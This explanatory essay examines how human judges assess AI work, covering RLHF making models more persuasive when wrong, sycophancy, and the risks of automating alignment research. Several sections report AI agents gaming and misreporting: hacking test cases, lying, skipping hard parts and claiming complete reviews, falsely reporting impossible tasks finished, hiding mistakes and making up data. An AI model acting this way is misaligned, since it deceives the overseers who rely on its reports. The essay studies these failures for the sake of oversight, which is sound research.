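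Both solutions supply an answer key. The digits had labels, the story and exam questions had correct options, the competition code had tests, and the misleading summaries had flaws that their writers had recorded. The experiments therefore show whether help lets a judge recognize a correct answer or a flaw that is already known. They provide little evidence about choices like the one between the two translations of *Elle n'a jamais su dire non*, where the judge sees everything and still has to decide what to value. UK AISI says that researchers still need benchmarks for tasks without a single verifiable solution, such as giving research advice.

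Peer review is one task with a fuzzy standard that researchers have begun to study. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small trial based on a submission to ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. The original reviewers had rated the submission 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people who worked from the same AI-written critique rated it 5, 5, 5 and 6.

The second group agreed much more closely, but this isn't good evidence that they judged better. They had all read the same critique listing strengths and weaknesses, which may have steered them to the same points, a risk noted in the study. If the reviewer who gave an 8 had seen something valuable that the critique left out, closer agreement would have meant missing it. Four ratings of one submission also can't show much either way.

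The trial also ran in reverse, with an AI system inferring ratings from the original reviewers' written comments. It inferred 6, 8, 6 and 8, so none of the four sets of comments seemed to justify a rating as low as 3. Either the system misread the comments or a reviewer had reasons they did not write down, like the markers Sadler met who fitted their scores to a grade they had already chosen. An AI system that checks only the written comments could not assess a reason the reviewer left out.

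AAAI-26, a conference on artificial intelligence, tried AI reviews on a larger scale. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes questionnaires about whether an AI review raised important points that the human reviews had omitted, and whether it overlooked points that a human reviewer would probably have caught. The answers can show whether people found the reviews useful. But nobody can report a flaw that every reviewer missed, so a high score would not mean that the reviews were complete. *PaperCritic* (2026) presents a model that looks for unsound reasoning in papers, and warns against accepting a paper based only on the model's reviews.

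A larger trial could test whether AI critiques improve judges' assessments or just steer them. One group of judges would read a paper without help, a second would all get the same AI critique, and each judge in a third would get a critique from a different model. If only the judges who shared a critique agreed more closely than the unaided ones, the critique was probably steering them. The researchers could also add a false objection to some of the critiques and count how many judges repeated it. They would know that the objection was wrong, even though they still had no correct verdict on the paper to compare with the judges' assessments.

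## When human approval stops tracking quality

Suppose an editor who reads no French pays a translator for each chapter she approves. The first chapter has 20 clumsy English sentences and 20 mistranslations. She sends back the clumsy sentences, and the translator starts taking more care over his English. The tenth chapter might have one clumsy sentence but still 20 mistranslations. The translation is better, but nearly all the remaining errors are ones she can't see. The translator doesn't have to intend this, because he is only responding to her complaints.

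Much the same happens when a judge rates many outputs and picks the highest-rated one. Suppose a model writes many answers to a hard question, and a judge rates each one poor, good or excellent.

| Kind of answer | Share of all answers | Rated poor | Rated good | Rated excellent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60% | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| Obviously wrong | 30% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Convincing but wrong | 10% | 0% | 70% | 30% |

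Convincing errors get the top rating more often than correct answers do here, because an answer that doesn't have to be true can offer exactly the evidence a reader hopes for. If the judge picks the top-rated answer and breaks ties at random, the result depends on how many answers there are.

| Number of answers | Choice is correct | Choice is obviously wrong | Choice is convincing but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
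| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 5 | 80% | under 1% | 20% |
| 50 | 67% | 0% | 33% |

Choosing from five answers helps a lot because it lets the rater avoid the obvious errors. Choosing from 50 is worse than choosing from five, because 50 answers nearly always include one that she rates excellent, and a third of her excellent ratings go to convincing errors. Even if convincing errors were no more likely than correct answers to be rated excellent, they would make up one in seven of her choices from a large pool, compared with one in ten of all answers.

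If this judge accepts everything she rates good or excellent, she is wrong about 10 percent of randomly chosen answers and 33 percent of answers that rank first out of 50, even though she judges both the same way. Testing her on ordinary outputs would therefore not show how well she judges outputs selected for her approval.

Training a model on people's preferences, as in the backflip experiment, is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). It has a similar effect to choosing among finished answers, but it can also produce errors more convincing than any the model wrote before.

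*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) examines sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's beliefs even when they are wrong. This tendency often increases during the training that is supposed to improve the model's behaviour. If people comparing two answers tend to prefer the one that accepts their premises, the reward model can learn to score agreement highly. Training against that reward can then make the model agree with false premises more often.

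### Judges who approved more and knew less

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) affects the people who judge a model's work. They had people check work the model produced before and after this training, on tasks where the researchers knew the right answers.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 judges, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests on it.

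The researchers tried two rewards for the reading task. One imitated people's general preferences between chatbot answers, and the other imitated people's verdicts on arguments about these passages. For programming, they rewarded each program for passing its two simplest tests, because a trial had shown that people usually wrote only two or three simple tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers that judges accepted |
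|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers were barely more correct after training. With the second reading reward, judges did worse than chance. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise does not come from a change in which questions it got wrong.

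The judges put in as much effort after training as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both times, and spent slightly longer on programs written after training (558 seconds on average, up from 540). But training made the model better at defending wrong answers. Before, it sometimes began by arguing for one answer and ended by arguing for the other. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and the evidence it invented was more persuasive.

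In the programming task, wrong programs from the untrained model usually failed the first test a judge wrote, but some of the trained model's wrong programs passed all the judge's tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8 percent of the full set of tests and the untrained model's passed 58.3 percent, but the judge caught only the untrained model's errors. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, so judges relied more on their own tests.

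In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (ICLR Blogposts), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later reported serious problems with the experiment. During training, the code had cut the passages from about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to fewer than 500. They estimated that this left 86 to 88 percent of the questions without enough information to answer them. The program that scored the answers was not given the passages, so it could reward a persuasive argument but could not check whether it was true.

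They reran the training for one of the two reading rewards with a newer model, and gave both the model and the scoring program the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, but they did not see the original pattern of rewards rising while accuracy fell. They did not repeat the human judging or rerun the programming task, and they would be somewhat surprised if the flaws they found explained most of the effect in that task.

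*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen's team. They say that many companies also cut long texts when they lack the computing power to process them, and that hiding the passage simulates judging without time to check it.

The critique seems right that we can learn little about ordinary training from the reading results, since a developer would normally avoid training a model on questions it can't answer. But people did accept more wrong answers, and the flaws help explain why. The model had almost no chance of learning to be right, so the main thing it could improve was how right it sounded. A model might be in a similar position on a research problem that it can't solve and its judges can't check. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people.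 When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for being correct instead, its accuracy improved and its wrong answers misled people much less often.

### Reports of work that models did not do

More capable models can mislead a judge by exaggerating what they have done. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike says Claude Sonnet 3.7, an early 2025 model, "loves hacking test cases", and OpenAI's o3 lied a lot. Models improved considerably during 2025 on a test in which one AI tries to provoke bad behaviour and another judges the result. Leike calls this test very imperfect but the best available.

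Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay, is less positive about some of the same models. Its author, Greenblatt, gave Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 large research tasks and found that they often skipped the difficult parts, then supplied long lists of what they had done, sometimes with neat tick marks. When Greenblatt asked directly whether they had followed all the instructions, they typically admitted they had not.

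Having a second AI review the work helped, but the reviewer sometimes accepted a misleading write-up even after Greenblatt told it which kind of cheating to look for. A run that cheated could look better than one that didn't, even if it got less done. This evidence comes mostly from one person's experience with unusually hard tasks, and Greenblatt expects these problems to be much rarer in everyday programming.

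*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Tosato, 2026) describes a more systematic test, in which twelve AI agents were asked to review sets of files and the researchers compared each agent's final report with the record of what it had opened. In 67.9 percent of runs, the agent did not read every file. In 80.4 percent of those runs, or about 55 percent of all runs (0.679 × 0.804), it either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap.

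The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed these about 1.8 times as often as agents that read everything. Making agents share the work with other agents led them to read more files, but most of the remaining incomplete reviews were still misleading.

Models behave worse when they can't do the task. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own tests on impossible programming tasks, where the honest response is to say that the task can't be done. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29 percent of samples. *Not solved* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed six cases of models hiding mistakes and making up data, though these don't show how common such behavior is.

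Models may be cheating less. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a December report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. In April, Greenblatt had estimated about a 70 percent chance that cheating would fall greatly within a year, but thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on tasks that are very difficult to check. The December report doesn't rule this out, because cheating can be counted only when somebody recognises it.

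### Which research judgements matter

Some AI companies hope to have AI agents do a growing share of the research into making AI safe. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could go badly wrong even if none of the agents is secretly working against people. In short:

1. Deciding whether a new model is safe involves fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise.
2. Reviewers will miss errors in this work, and nobody can safely wait for experience to reveal them.
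3. Errors in AI research will be harder to spot than errors in human research, and more of them will be related.
4. So a safety assessment that combines the agents' results could look convincing and be badly mistaken.

The work is fuzzy because nobody can directly measure what a powerful model would do if it had the chance to cause serious harm. Researchers use substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on models they have trained to misbehave, then must judge how much the results say about the new model. Even a routine test involves small decisions about which behaviours to look for and how to interpret an ambiguous response.

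Leike, responding to a shorter version of this argument, accepts that research is full of such decisions but thinks most of them matter little. That is plausible for the layout of a graph, but less so for the choice of behaviours to test, since a model could pass because nobody tested for the behaviour that mattered. *Alignment is not solved* adds that decisions about research taste take up only a small fraction of researchers' time, but time is a poor measure of their importance, because a team can choose the wrong project in an afternoon and spend months on it.

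Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* gives another reason to think that the first step overstates the difficulty. Some safety research just has to improve a number, such as how often a model cheats. Much of the rest resembles ordinary science, where researchers can test an interpretation by running another experiment, and people have a fairly good record of evaluating such work. Carlsmith is more worried about "conceptual research", such as developing a safety strategy that nobody can test yet. People can evaluate it only by thinking and arguing, as in philosophy, and they often still disagree. Carlsmith accepts that a safety assessment is partly this kind of work, since someone has to fit the results of many different experiments together.

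### Checking the worker as well as the work

When people find an output hard to judge, they can also evaluate the process that produced it, a distinction Carlsmith draws. For example, someone who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate can try to follow the physics, or can look into how the book was reviewed and the reputations of the professors who wrote it.

Most real judgements combine an assessment of the output with an assessment of whoever produced it. A detective may believe Bob's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob seems unlikely to be able to invent a story that good. If Bob were far cleverer, the same alibi would be weaker evidence. A manager who checks an employee's work may catch innocent mistakes but miss bugs the employee has hidden on purpose. The checks may still be enough if the manager has good reason to think the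 employee is honest.

Checking the record of an agent's actions is a good reply to the claim that reviewers will miss errors, and the test of file reviews supports it. An agent could claim in its report that it had read everything, but the record showed which files it had opened. The record can't show whether the agent understood what it read or whether its conclusion was sensible.

Researchers can study how a model's behaviour carries over from tasks they can check to tasks they can't. Suppose people can evaluate physics problems at the first two levels of difficulty but not at the third. Researchers can train a model on the first level and test it on the second. If it does well, that is some evidence that it will also do well on the third. Bowkis and colleagues answer that nobody can confirm this directly without evaluating the third level, which is what people couldn't do to begin with.

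Carlsmith's most hopeful suggestion is to automate the easily tested research first, then use it to improve methods for judging the rest. For example, AI agents could run many experiments on debate to find out when it leads people to correct answers. Researchers could also keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can reproduce them with the model's help.

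This would probably produce better methods for judging physics. It is less clear that those methods would work for judging a safety strategy, because nobody has a correct answer to hold back. Carlsmith acknowledges the difficulty and suggests practising on narrower questions in philosophy, where people often agree that an argument is good even when they disagree about its conclusion.

Leike's simpler reply is that people will continue to evaluate the important results for a while, and can change the models' instructions when they notice a repeated mistake. *Alignment is not solved* points out that people should be able to understand the work of an AI researcher at about their own level, since it is in their own field. Human review should catch many errors, but it will miss those that people don't notice, and reviewers may have to hurry if agents produce papers much faster than people do.

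Leike also suggests having models try many ideas, filtering the findings, and repeating the most interesting experiments many times. Repetition is a good way to eliminate results that were due to chance. Filtering is riskier if it selects the findings that impress a reviewer, because that is like choosing the best-rated of 50 answers.

### Judgements that nobody can safely test

People often discover their mistakes by acting on them. A company that adopts a bad sales plan loses money and tries another. Bowkis and colleagues credit much of the progress in physics to this kind of correction, and note that it works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to check.

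*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a UK AISI researcher for colleagues, explains that safety research may not be able to rely on direct tests because the most direct ones are often the most dangerous. Giving a new drug to patients shows whether it works, but a patient may die if it doesn't. Testing the drug on cells in a dish is safe but gives less evidence of what it will do in a person.

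Someone training an AI to make money can choose among many levels of risk. They can begin with a simulated trading account, then give the AI a real one, and eventually let it run a company. Each step gives more direct feedback but puts more money at risk. Research to make AI more capable also gets fairly safe feedback, because a good idea eventually raises a model's scores.

Nobody should test whether a very powerful model is safe by releasing it and waiting to see if it causes a catastrophe. One safer alternative is to ask reviewers whether the safety research looks good, but optimising for their approval can again produce work that looks better than it is. The note therefore leaves open whether safety research has tasks with feedback that is both reasonably safe and reasonably direct.

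Carlsmith similarly argues that developers can try again if a flawed judgement of AI work spoils an attempt to make a model more capable, but may not get another chance if it leaves a serious flaw in the case for releasing a dangerous model. Experiments on weaker models are still useful, but someone has to judge how far their results apply to stronger ones.

### Ten papers that share an assumption

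Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect AI agents' research errors to be harder to find than human ones. Training for approval removes the errors that reviewers notice. AI agents may also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to check for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. Later research may rely on arguments that people can't follow.

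The errors may also be related. Human research groups can share a mistake, as physicists did over the aether, but copies of one AI model also share their training. If a model tends to overlook a certain weakness in an experiment, a hundred copies of it probably will too. Leike agrees that this is a concern, but expects human review to help correct it.

Related uncertainty can cause trouble even if every paper is correct and honest about its limits. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new model is not scheming but all depend on the same theory of how models behave.

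Suppose there is initially a 20 percent chance that the model is scheming. Ten papers each report a different test, which a safe model always passes and a scheming one passes half the time. The model passes all ten. If the tests are independent, a scheming model would pass them all only once in 1,024 attempts, so the chance that the model is scheming falls to about 0.02 percent.

Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the shared theory is false, and that if it is false, a scheming model passes every test. A scheming model would then pass all ten about 10.1 percent of the time:

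0.9 × (1 ÷ 1,024) + 0.1 × 1 = 0.101

The chance that this model is scheming is therefore:

(0.2 × 0.101) ÷ (0.2 × 0.101 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.025

This is 2.5 percent, about 100 times the first figure. Another ninety papers based on the same theory would lower it only to about 2.4 percent, though the evidence would look ten times as strong.

Human researchers can make this mistake too, but AI agents could make it worse by producing many more papers with the same hidden assumption. One remedy is for an agent to pick out a few key papers, so that people have fewer connections to work out. Bowkis and colleagues point out that people then have to trust the agent's judgement about which papers matter. It may be better to look for an experiment whose result would differ if the shared theory were false, but someone has to notice the assumption first.
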